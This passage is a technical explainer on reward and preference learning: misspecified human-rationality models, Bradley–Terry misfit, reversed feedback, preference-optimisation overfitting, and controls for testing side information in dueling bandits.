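*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the system uses the wrong β, and shows that a higher assumed β makes the system more confident whether or not the answers are right. Suppose a system is told that one of two candidates is better by one point, but not which one, and starts by giving each an equal chance of being better. The person picks the better one 60% of the time, so the true β is about 0.4. The worse candidate wins most of the first five answers 32% of the time. If it leads three to two, a system with the correct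 β gives it a 60% chance of being better, while one that assumes β = 3 gives it 95%. If it leads four to one, these figures rise to 77% and 99.99%.

Ghosal and colleagues propose estimating β first. In simulated navigation tasks, each person answered five questions for each of four known goals, 20 in all, and the system used these answers to estimate β. It then used five more answers to infer an unknown goal. When the answers were very noisy, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1 and nearly as well as knowing the true β. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side.

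In a product interview, a calibration question might be "If you cared only about price, which would you choose?" Twenty such answers give only a rough estimate of the person's accuracy. If 12 are right, the textbook 95% interval runs from 39% to 81%, which rules out an accuracy of 95% but not 75%. People may also answer more consistently when following an assigned goal than when judging by their own taste, which would make the estimate of β too high.

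### When the model of the person is wrong

A wrong β changes how much each answer counts, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with several kinds of bias and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed noisy but sensible choices with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between the biases. For example, one simulated person was short-sighted and took a nearby reward because a better one was too far away to see. The learner that assumed sensible choices concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

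Ghosal and colleagues are more optimistic, having found that a noisy-choice model with an estimated β could handle many systematic biases. The two results are compatible because an estimated β will be low when the model fits badly, which reduces the weight given to each answer. A fixed β of 10 keeps that weight high. However, a low β only delays the error if the bias is always in the same direction, because enough answers will still produce high confidence in the wrong candidate.

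*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two theorems about how accurate the model of the person needs to be. Both are about learning from demonstrations, in which a person shows the system what to do. The first shows that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred preferences. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice.

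The second theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the preference parameters, which means that it curves downwards by at least some amount c. Then

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller error. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real demonstrations in a lunar-landing game, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the preferences.

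For comparisons, the constant c depends on how strong the preference is. Suppose the person chooses A 60% of the time, but the model would predict 65% from the true scores. The KL divergence is 0.005, and fitting the answers shifts the score difference by 0.21. If the person instead chooses A 99.9% of the time and the model would predict 99%, the KL divergence is similar, at 0.007, but the score difference shifts by 2.3. Strong preferences are therefore good evidence about which candidate is better but poor evidence about how much better, unless the model of the person is very accurate.

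### Combining several kinds of feedback

Combining different kinds of feedback requires a model for each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) sets out separate models for six kinds, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. If the system overrates one kind, that kind can outweigh all the others.

Suppose A has won six of ten comparisons with B, and each answer is right 60% of the time. The person also gives one demonstration that favours B, which the system treats as 95% reliable. Starting from equal odds, the system now gives B a 90% probability of being better. If the demonstration is in fact no more reliable than a comparison, the system should instead give A a 60% probability of being better. The combined probability doesn't show that the comparisons and the demonstration disagree. It therefore helps to compute a separate estimate from each kind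 of feedback and check whether they differ by more than noise can explain.

A wrong β can also lead the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more information than comparisons when β was high but less when it was low, even when β was the same for both. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons can therefore waste the first part of an interview when β is low.

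Another common shortcut is to treat each piece of feedback as independent. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that when a person can choose between kinds of feedback, the choice itself is informative. Switching a robot off, for example, suggests a more serious problem than correcting its path. In a simulation, a model that used this information ruled out more wrong explanations, but it had no advantage when the person picked the kind of feedback at random.

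### What a misspecified Bradley–Terry model estimates

If no set of scores can reproduce the preferences, a Bradley–Terry model still gives an answer, and that answer depends on which pairs the system asked about. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that, given unlimited data, fitting the model minimises

Σ (share of comparisons on the pair) · KL(true probability, model probability),

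where the sum runs over all pairs. Pairs that come up often therefore get a close fit at the expense of the others.

The cycle from earlier shows the effect. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The table gives the fitted probabilities when each pair makes up a third of the comparisons, and when the pair A and B makes up 80% and the other two pairs make up 10% each.

| Pair | True probability | Equal shares | 80% on A and B |
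|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

When 80% of the comparisons are between A and B, the model ranks A first, C second and B last, so it gets the order wrong for both of the rarely compared pairs (A and C, B and C). If most comparisons had been between B and C, it would have ranked B first. When a bandit algorithm chooses the questions, its early choices can therefore determine which candidate ranks first.

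More data doesn't remove the error that comes from using the wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on simulated comparisons that either followed Bradley–Terry or departed from it in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the pairwise probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley–Terry and 6.6 when they didn't. The error in the scores, measured against the best-fitting ones, fell to a similar level in both cases, so stable scores are not evidence that the model is right.

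The theorem suggests checking the model by refitting it with equal weight on every pair that has enough answers. If Bradley–Terry holds, the new weights should change the result only by chance. If the ranking changes by more than chance would explain, the model is misspecified for these preferences, and the designer should use direct counts for the pairs that decide the winner.

How the comparisons were produced can also be a warning sign. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits if the winning and losing options are independent of each other. The model may not fit if the winners are edited versions of the losers. But dependence alone doesn't prove the model wrong, since some dependent data also follow Bradley–Terry.

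### Wrong answers and missing answers

Wrong feedback can do more harm than missing feedback. Gan and colleagues tested their agents with 20% of the feedback reversed at random and, separately, with half of it missing. Their best method had a regret of 262 with clean feedback, 306 with half missing and 322 with 20% reversed. Its accuracy on new requests was 46%, 43% and 37%, respectively. All seven agents that learned from feedback had higher regret with reversed feedback than with missing feedback, but they shared the same simulated users, so the seven results are not independent.

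The arithmetic is the same for comparisons. If a share f of the answers is reversed, A's expected win rate is f + (1 − 2f)·p instead of p. Its distance from 1/2 shrinks to 1 − 2f times its original size, while the noise in each answer stays about the same, so it takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many answers to see which candidate is better.

| Share reversed | Expected win rate if p = 0.6 | Answers worth one clean answer |
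|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 25 |

Reversing about 15% of the answers does as much harm as losing half of them, since either doubles the number that must be collected. With 20% reversed, the cautious interval for A and B needs about 980 answers to exclude 1/2, instead of 350. With more answers, it would also narrow around 0.56 and eventually exclude the true value of 0.6.

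Noisy answers can make a clean estimate worse if the system counts them in full. If ten answers from a careless source are added to ten clean answers about a pair, they make it easier to tell which candidate is better only if fewer than about 29% of them are reversed. For a single added answer, the probability of reversal must be below about 26%. Both limits follow from the earlier threshold for dependency weights, with w = 1 − 2f, where f is the probability that an added answer is reversed.

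If the system knows f, it can avoid this problem. It subtracts 1/2 from each outcome, multiplies the careless outcomes by 1 − 2f, and divides the total by

n + m·(1 − 2f)²,

where n is the number of clean answers and m the number of careless ones. Adding 1/2 back gives the estimate of p. Twenty answers with 20% reversed then count as 7.2 clean ones, and the half-width for A and B falls from 0.48 to 0.37. With this weighting, any source with fewer than half its answers reversed helps a little. Asking some questions twice gives a rough estimate of f, provided that the person doesn't simply remember the first answer.

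### Earlier evidence on doubling the feedback

Older experiments with simulated robots show how far extra answers can make up for noise. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had a program compare short clips of a robot's behaviour and reversed a set share of its answers. Their method, also called RIME, ignores answers that disagree strongly with its current predictions and reverses those to which it assigns almost zero probability. PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, accepts every answer. The table shows the effect of doubling the feedback when 30% of the program's answers are reversed. Results are averages over five runs, given as scores for the first two tasks and success rates for the third.

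| Task | Starting number of answers | RIME | RIME, doubled | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 | 493 | 741 | 230 | 431 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,000 | 117 | 301 | 125 | 165 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 39% | 80% | 18% | 22% |

Doubling the feedback raised every average, but PEBBLE's gains on the last two tasks are too small to be reliable. At higher error rates, RIME still scored poorly even with ten times as much feedback. With 40% of the answers reversed, its walking score was 498 with 1,000 answers and 555 with 10,000. By the formula above, 10,000 such answers are equivalent to about 400 clean ones.

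Some of the improvement at high error rates may not come from the answers. Reversing 50% of the answers makes them random, so they contain no information, but the walking score still rose from 145 to 217 when the number of answers increased from 5,000 to 10,000. A rise of 57 points at a 40% error rate is therefore weak evidence that the extra feedback helped.

Methods designed to get more out of each answer were often more fragile. One of them, SURF, adds the model's own confident predictions to the data as if a person had given those answers. Averaged over five error rates, it did worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks, scoring 211 against PEBBLE's 692 on two-legged walking. The added predictions are unreliable because the model learns from wrong answers and then produces more of them.

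RIME's filter carries a similar risk. It reverses an answer if the model gave that answer a probability below one in a thousand, so an overconfident model can turn correct feedback into support for its own mistake. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model a better starting point. In a two-legged walking task with 30% of the answers reversed, removing that starting point lowered the score from 741 to 457. Tracking the share of answers the filter rejects is a useful check, since a rising share may mean that the model is wrong or that the person's taste has changed.

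Five students with no background in robotics also gave 100 answers each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40% of their answers disagreed with a scoring rule written by experts, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row. If those disagreements had been random reversals, 100 answers would have been only as informative as four clean ones. More likely, the students disagreed with the rule mainly on close calls, or had a consistent idea of a good backflip that the rule didn't capture. The rate of disagreement with an expert is therefore a poor estimate of f.

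### Overfitting in preference optimisation

A different problem arises when developers train a language model on a fixed file of comparisons. Preference optimisation makes the preferred answers more likely, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the version before this training. If τ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result satisfies

new odds of A over B = reference odds · (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ),

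where p is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer A.

Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the penalty stops working when p is close to 1. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce A or B, and τ is 5, which is a strong penalty. If people prefer A 60% of the time, the new model should produce A 52% of the time. If they prefer it 99% of the time, that rises to 71%. But if they always prefer A, p/(1 − p) is infinite, and the new model should never produce B, however strong the penalty.

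This matters because such files often contain only one judgement per pair, so the observed preference is 100% even if the true one is 60%. In practice, the effect is weaker than the formula suggests, because training stops before the odds become infinite and answers to similar questions limit each other. The signs are nearly perfect agreement with the training comparisons and no improvement on new ones. One remedy is to treat a single win as less than certain; counting it as a preference of two in three would raise A's share only to 53%. Azar and colleagues propose a loss function with a finite target for the gap between the two answers.

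Developers can also train a separate reward model on the comparisons and use its scores to train the language model. A more accurate reward model isn't always more effective for this training. Pukdee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Razin and others, which found that rewards with high variance are more effective.

A language model learns from differences between scores. Suppose it produces three answers equally often. An accurate reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, in the right order. A less accurate one scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, reversing the last two. In basic policy-gradient training, the update towards the best answer is proportional to how far its score is above the average. That difference is 0.01 with the accurate reward model and 0.63 with the other, so the language model learns about 63 times faster at first from the less accurate one.

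Multiplying all the scores by 63 would remove the difference in this example, but it would also weaken the penalty for leaving the reference model relative to the scores. Developers should therefore check both accuracy and how much the scores vary among the answers that the language model produces. Pukdee and colleagues add that widely spaced scores are easier to learn from comparisons. When they spread the scores out evenly without changing their order, the trained models ranked more pairs correctly, especially when data were scarce.

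Neither problem carries over directly to a bandit system that uses confidence intervals. After a single win, the interval is still wider than the whole range of probabilities, so the system keeps requesting comparisons. Slow learning from a reward model does not arise in a system that only chooses among K existing candidates.

### Feedback that adds nothing

Accurate feedback can still be useless or distracting. Gan and colleagues varied the share of requests that described the tool the user needed. When no requests did, a language model chose the right tool 24% of the time without any record of the user's past choices and 33% with a full record. When every request described or named the tool, accuracy was 93% without the record and 74% with it. The record was correct, but the model gave it too much weight. A designer can detect this problem by removing the record from requests that are already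 clear. If accuracy rises, the system should use the record only when a request leaves the choice open.

Larger sets of candidates are another case where more feedback may not help. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) studies a system that shows q candidates at once and learns only which one the person picks. The chance of picking a candidate is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the set, and each score is linear in d features. Saha proves that worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as √(dT) for every q. An algorithm that only compares pairs already achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

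For a single feature, the information from one choice is the variance of the feature among the candidates shown, weighted by their chances of being picked. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, this variance is at most 1/4. A pair with one candidate at each end reaches 1/4 when both are equally likely to be picked, so adding eight more candidates can't increase the information.

Counting the losers separately would make the larger set look more informative than it is. Suppose the system shows ten candidates, five at each end, and the person picks one. Treating this choice as nine separate wins gives a total information of 5/4 instead of the true 1/4, which makes the confidence intervals about 2.2 times too narrow. The system should use the probability of the whole choice instead.

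The theorem covers the worst case, with feedback that reveals only the winner. Saha notes that larger sets may still help when some candidates are clearly better than others. A full ranking also gives more information than the winner alone, because it shows the winner, then the winner among the rest, and so on. With four candidates of nearly equal score, two at each end of the feature, a ranking gives about 2.6 times as much information as one comparison. This assumes that the person makes every choice by the same rule, without losing interest towards the end of the list. If ranking the four takes more than about 2.6 times as long as comparing two, comparing pairs gives more information in the same time.

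## Testing whether side information helped

Wang and colleagues tested the augmented confidence bound on five simulated tasks and reported that borrowing lowered regret. But borrowing also narrows the intervals, so the system explores less, which can lower regret in a short run even if the borrowed answers are irrelevant. A designer would need further controls to tell whether the similarities themselves helped.

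### The five tasks

| Task | Candidates | Rounds | Source of the preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 2,000 | Rankings by 5,000 customers |
| Cars | 10 | 2,000 | Rankings by 60 US users of Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| DTLZ2 and DTLZ7 | 100 each | 200 | Distance from a randomly chosen favourite |
| Language-model responses | 20 for each of 5 prompts | 2,000 | Scores from a reward model based on GPT-2 |

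For sushi and cars, p(i,j) is the share of people who ranked i above j. DTLZ2 and DTLZ7 are standard test problems in which designs are judged on three competing objectives. For each problem, Wang and colleagues generated 100 designs, picked one at random as the favourite, and gave the others scores that fall with distance from it. In the last task, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the reward model's scores into preference probabilities.

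Five existing methods served as baselines. Two of them, RUCB and double Thompson sampling (DTS), use only direct counts. DTS chooses both candidates using randomly drawn preference probabilities. The other three, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and VACDB, use features. Wang and colleagues added borrowing to RUCB and DTS to create IPEA-RUCB and IPEA-DTS, and ran every method with ten random seeds.

On the sushi and car tasks, the count-based methods beat the feature-based ones, and the versions with borrowing did better than both. On the DTLZ tasks, the feature-based methods beat RUCB and DTS, and IPEA-RUCB did better than IPEA-DTS. On the language-model responses, both versions with borrowing beat their originals, but only DTS and IPEA-DTS learned efficiently.

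The paper shows regret only as curves, with a band of half a standard deviation on either side of the mean. With ten runs, this is about 1.6 standard errors. If two methods have similar spread and their bands don't overlap, the difference between them is probably not due to chance.

### Why the feature-based methods did badly

The feature-based methods look much better in the paper that introduced VACDB. Di and colleagues compared the same three methods on 32 candidates described by five two-valued features, with 128 runs of 4,000 rounds each. VACDB had the lowest average regret, and CoLSTIM was slightly ahead of MaxInP. Di and colleagues simulated the answers from exactly the model these methods assume, and they tuned each method's confidence radius, the constant that sets the width of its intervals. Wang and colleagues used default settings and, for sushi and cars, preferences that did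 not come from a feature model. The two sets of results are compatible, but neither shows how tuned feature-based methods would perform on real preferences.

On the sushi and car tasks, VACDB's regret kept rising steadily, which means it kept showing candidates worse than the winner. Its layers may explain this. Once a layer's uncertainty is low enough for all its pairs, it stops updating its estimate and drops the same candidates in every later round. If a wrong feature model makes it drop the winner, more answers won't bring the winner back.

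In the language-model task, each response had 768 features but each prompt had only 20 responses, so a linear model had no advantage over fitting a separate score for each response. The logistic form was correct in this task, so the feature-based methods probably did poorly because of the number of features rather than misspecification.

None of the five baselines uses similarity between candidates, so the experiments don't show whether the augmented bound is better than a kernel method or CorrDuel's partial credits. The experiments also leave out the neural method of Verma and colleagues. It would have been a useful comparison on the DTLZ tasks, where scores peak at the favourite design, because a linear model can't represent such a peak in general.

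### Which pairs the methods asked about

Wang and colleagues also counted how many different pairs each method asked about. The counts cover 2,000 questions per method, which matches the total for ten runs of 200 questions. The last column shows how many equally common pairs would give the reported entropy, a measure of how evenly the questions were spread across pairs.

| Method | Distinct pairs, DTLZ2 | Distinct pairs, DTLZ7 | Equally common pairs, DTLZ7 |
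|---|---|---|---|
| RUCB | 1,651 | 1,650 | 1,540 |
| DTS | 1,658 | 1,668 | 1,570 |
| IPEA-RUCB | 1,020 | 875 | 620 |
| IPEA-DTS | 1,496 | 1,568 | 1,440 |
| VACDB | 687 | 484 | 17 |
| CoLSTIM | 351 | 171 | 62 |
| MaxInP | 83 | 89 | 52 |

Choosing 2,000 pairs at random from the 4,950 would give about 1,645 distinct pairs. RUCB and DTS compared very close to that number, so after 200 questions they had hardly begun to concentrate on good candidates. IPEA-RUCB compared far fewer distinct pairs, as expected if borrowing helps identify pairs to skip.

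VACDB compared 484 different pairs on DTLZ7, but most of its comparisons were between the same few pairs. Wang and colleagues see this as too little exploration and conclude that their own methods balance regret and diversity better. But choosing pairs at random would score almost perfectly on diversity, so diversity isn't valuable in itself. Repeating a few comparisons is a problem only if the method has settled on the wrong candidates, and the table can't show whether it has.

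Adding up ten runs also hides how many pairs were compared in each one. MaxInP may compare nearly the same pairs in different runs until it rules out a candidate, because its uncertainty doesn't depend on the answers. Its total of 89 pairs could mean 89 in every run or far fewer, so a count for each run would be more informative.

### What the simulations leave open

All the answers came from fixed matrices, so the simulated person never got tired or changed their mind. The sushi matrix also describes many customers, so each simulated answer is like asking a different one, and the noise comes from their disagreement. A system for one person faces a different kind of noise, such as hesitation between two types the person likes equally.

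The DTLZ tasks are built in a way that favours borrowing. A design's score depends on its distance from the favourite in ten design variables, and the similarity measure uses the same variables plus the three objectives, so similar designs tend to have similar scores. This may not be true of real candidates, as the fatty and plain tuna showed.

The coverage theorem doesn't apply at α = 0.1, which the main experiments used. Wang and colleagues also tried 0.51 and 0.8 on the sushi and car tasks. With ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the guarantee at 0.8 starts after about 2.8 million questions, but these runs had only 2,000. IPEA-RUCB had lower regret than RUCB at all three values. Both were sensitive to α, while DTS and IPEA-DTS hardly changed.

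The experiments also don't test the paper's warning that weak dependencies can slow learning. Every task used a similarity cut-off of 0.85, and the paper reports no runs with a looser cut-off, lower weights or wrong weights. It also doesn't separate the effect of the similarity graph from that of the language model's weights. On the language-model responses, the methods used side information from other prompts as well as from the same prompt, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

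Wang and colleagues published these experiments in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, and there is no known independent replication. The paper links to its code, where anyone reusing the results should check the spread of the DTLZ scores around the favourite, which determines how strong the preferences are and isn't given in the paper. They should also check whether IPEA-RUCB and the RUCB baseline differ in anything besides borrowing. Unlike standard RUCB, the published pseudocode for IPEA-RUCB never compares the champion with itself, and it can never have a favourite because the set of favourites starts empty and only shrinks.

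### Switching the side information off

The simplest control is to run the same program with an empty list of related pairs. The augmented bound then becomes the ordinary one, and everything else stays the same. *duelpy*, a Python package of dueling-bandit algorithms, may provide an independent check on the baseline. Its command-line experiments compare only regret, so measuring coverage requires separate code.

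The version without borrowing should be run at its own best value of α. In the running example, borrowing narrows the interval for A and B as much as lowering α from 0.51 to 0.23 would. Wang and colleagues found that 0.1, the lowest value they tried, generally worked well for IPEA-RUCB, but plain RUCB might have done better with an even lower value. Comparing both versions at the same α could therefore show a gain from side information that lowering α would also have produced. The tuning should use separate runs from the final comparison.

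In a simulation, both versions can receive the same answers, so if A wins its first comparison with B in one version, it should also win in the other. This removes some of the noise from the measured difference in regret. If that difference still has a standard deviation of 10 from run to run, ten pairs of runs have an 80% chance of detecting an average reduction of 10. Detecting a reduction of 5 with the same probability takes about 34 pairs. With real users, the designer can randomly assign people to the two versions, but will need a larger sample.

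The designer should fix the number of runs in advance and stop borrowing if the 95% interval for the saving includes zero. That result doesn't prove that borrowing does harm, but the weights take time and money and can introduce errors, so they should be used only if they have a demonstrated benefit.

### Shuffling the similarities

A system that borrows between candidates can beat one that doesn't just because its intervals are narrower. We can test for this by keeping the similarity graph and its weights but assigning candidates to places in the graph at random. If A used to borrow from B, a random candidate now borrows from another with the same weight. The number of links, the group sizes and the distribution of weights stay the same, but the links no longer reflect real similarities.

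The shuffle has to move whole candidates. Shuffling only the weights would leave similar candidates linked, so the borrowed answers could still be useful. That shuffle would test only whether the language model's weights add anything to the graph. Both kinds of shuffle should be easy to add to Wang and colleagues' experiments, which use prepared graphs and weights.

A single shuffle might do well or badly by luck. With 19 shuffles, the real similarities have only a 5% chance of coming first if they are no better than random ones. The designer should average each version over enough runs for the order to be stable. If the real similarities don't beat all 19, the designer should stop borrowing, even if the system beats the version without side information, because a lower α would probably give the same gain without any weights.

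This test should use preferences that don't come from the similarity measure. On the DTLZ tasks, the real similarities should beat shuffled ones almost automatically. The sushi and car matrices are a better choice because they come from people's rankings.

### Measuring coverage

Regret doesn't show whether the intervals contain the true probabilities, but researchers can check this in simulations, where those probabilities are known. Wang and colleagues had the true matrix for every task, so they could have measured coverage, but they report only regret and the spread of questions.

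For the running example, we can calculate coverage exactly. Suppose A truly beats B 60% of the time. There are ten direct answers and 20 about C and D with a weight of 0.8, out of 100 questions in total. With α = 0.1, the half-width is

√(0.1 × 4.605 / 30) / 0.867 = 0.143.

The estimate is the combined number of wins for A and C, divided by 26. The interval contains 0.6 if the estimate is between 0.457 and 0.743, which means 12 to 19 combined wins. The binomial distribution gives the probability of a total in this range for any true win rate of C over D. The table also shows results for α = 0.51.

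| C's true win rate over D | Coverage, α = 0.1 | Coverage, α = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 90% | 99.8% |
| 48%, as the theorem assumes | 86% | 99.7% |
| 60%, the same as A over B | 70% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 41% | 91.7% |

At α = 0.1, the interval misses the truth 30% of the time even when the two pairs behave identically, because the weight of 0.8 then pushes the estimate too high. If C beats D 70% of the time, the interval misses more than half the time. In that case, the MIN-UCB interval with a correct bias bound of V = 0.1 would contain the truth 84% of the time. At α = 0.51, the interval is wide enough to cover most of the error, but only while there are few answers.

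The calculation treats the number of answers as fixed. A full test has to run the whole algorithm, because the choice of questions can also affect coverage.

1. Build several preference matrices. Some should match the assumed similarities, some should give similar candidates different preferences, and some should contain cycles.
2. Choose the pair to check before each run, and run the algorithm for as many questions as a real interview would have.
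3. Record whether the final interval contains the true probability.
4. Repeat with new answers, and report coverage separately for each kind of matrix.

Checking one pair per run keeps the results independent, because intervals from the same run can share borrowed answers. With 1,000 runs, a coverage of 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point. With ten runs, as in the regret experiments, the standard error would be about nine points.

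The designer has to choose the target coverage, because the theory doesn't give a useful one at α = 0.1. After 100 questions, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an interval with a fixed number of answers misses the true value at most 80% of the time. If the target is 90%, coverage below 88% in 1,000 runs on any realistic kind of matrix is a reason to stop borrowing or widen the intervals. Pairs that include the winner need a separate test, because average coverage over all pairs can be high even when the system eliminates the best candidate.

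### Corrupting the weights on purpose

The coverage test can also show how accurate the weights need to be. In the running example, 0.8 is the correct weight if C beats D 48% of the time, and coverage at α = 0.1 is then 86%. With the same answers, coverage falls to 62% if the weight is 0.6 and to 64% if it is 1. An error of 0.2 in either direction makes the interval miss more than twice as often.

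In a full simulation, the designer can start from correct weights and add errors of increasing size. The designer should test random errors separately from errors in a shared direction. Random errors partly cancel when a pair borrows from many others, but if a language model sets every weight 0.1 too high, the errors don't cancel. It's also worth replacing some weights with those of unrelated pairs, since an annotator can completely misread a description.

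The results are useful only if the designer knows how large the errors are likely to be. Asking the annotator the same questions again shows how much the weights vary, but not whether they are right on average. In the judge data described earlier, stated preference probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, so 0.1 to 0.2 is a reasonable starting range for the errors. If plausible errors push coverage below the target, or raise regret above that of the version without borrowing, the system shouldn't use these weights.

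The regret may also stay the same however badly the weights are corrupted. This may be because the weights don't affect which questions the system asks, rather than because the method is robust. In that case, the designer doesn't need to collect them.

### Keeping some direct comparisons in reserve

To test whether the similarities are right for real people, which simulations can't do, the system has to set aside some direct comparisons and never use them to estimate preferences, choose questions or set weights. It should pick these pairs at random from those with borrowed evidence, because the pairs the algorithm tends to ask about aren't typical. For each reserved pair, it records its estimate before the person answers.

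Suppose the system reserves 40 comparisons on pairs that each have a borrowed estimate of 0.77, like A over B. If the estimates are right, the favoured candidates should win about 31 of the 40. If they win only 24, the estimates are probably too high, since correct estimates would lead to a result that low about 1% of the time. About 50 reserved comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 0.6 instead of 0.77. When the estimates differ between pairs, the system can compare their average with the overall win rate of the favoured candidates.

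The Brier score can then show whether borrowing makes the predictions better or worse. For a pair with no direct answers, a system without side information would predict 0.5 and score 0.25. If the true probability is 0.6, a borrowed estimate of 0.77 has an expected score of 0.269, which is worse than using no side information. The ordinary weighted average from the running example, 0.66, would score 0.244. These differences are small compared with the noise in single answers, so reliably telling 0.269 from 0.25 takes about 1,500 reserved answers.

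One person can't answer that many extra questions, and even 40 would take up a fifth of a 200-question interview. A company with 750 users could ask each of them two questions, but the result would describe the average user, so people with unusual tastes could still get bad estimates. After the test, the system can add the reserved answers to the direct counts, as long as it collects new ones for the next test.

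The system should stop borrowing if the favoured candidates' win rate differs from the average estimate by more than two standard errors, or if, after the planned number of answers, the Brier score is no better with borrowing than without it.
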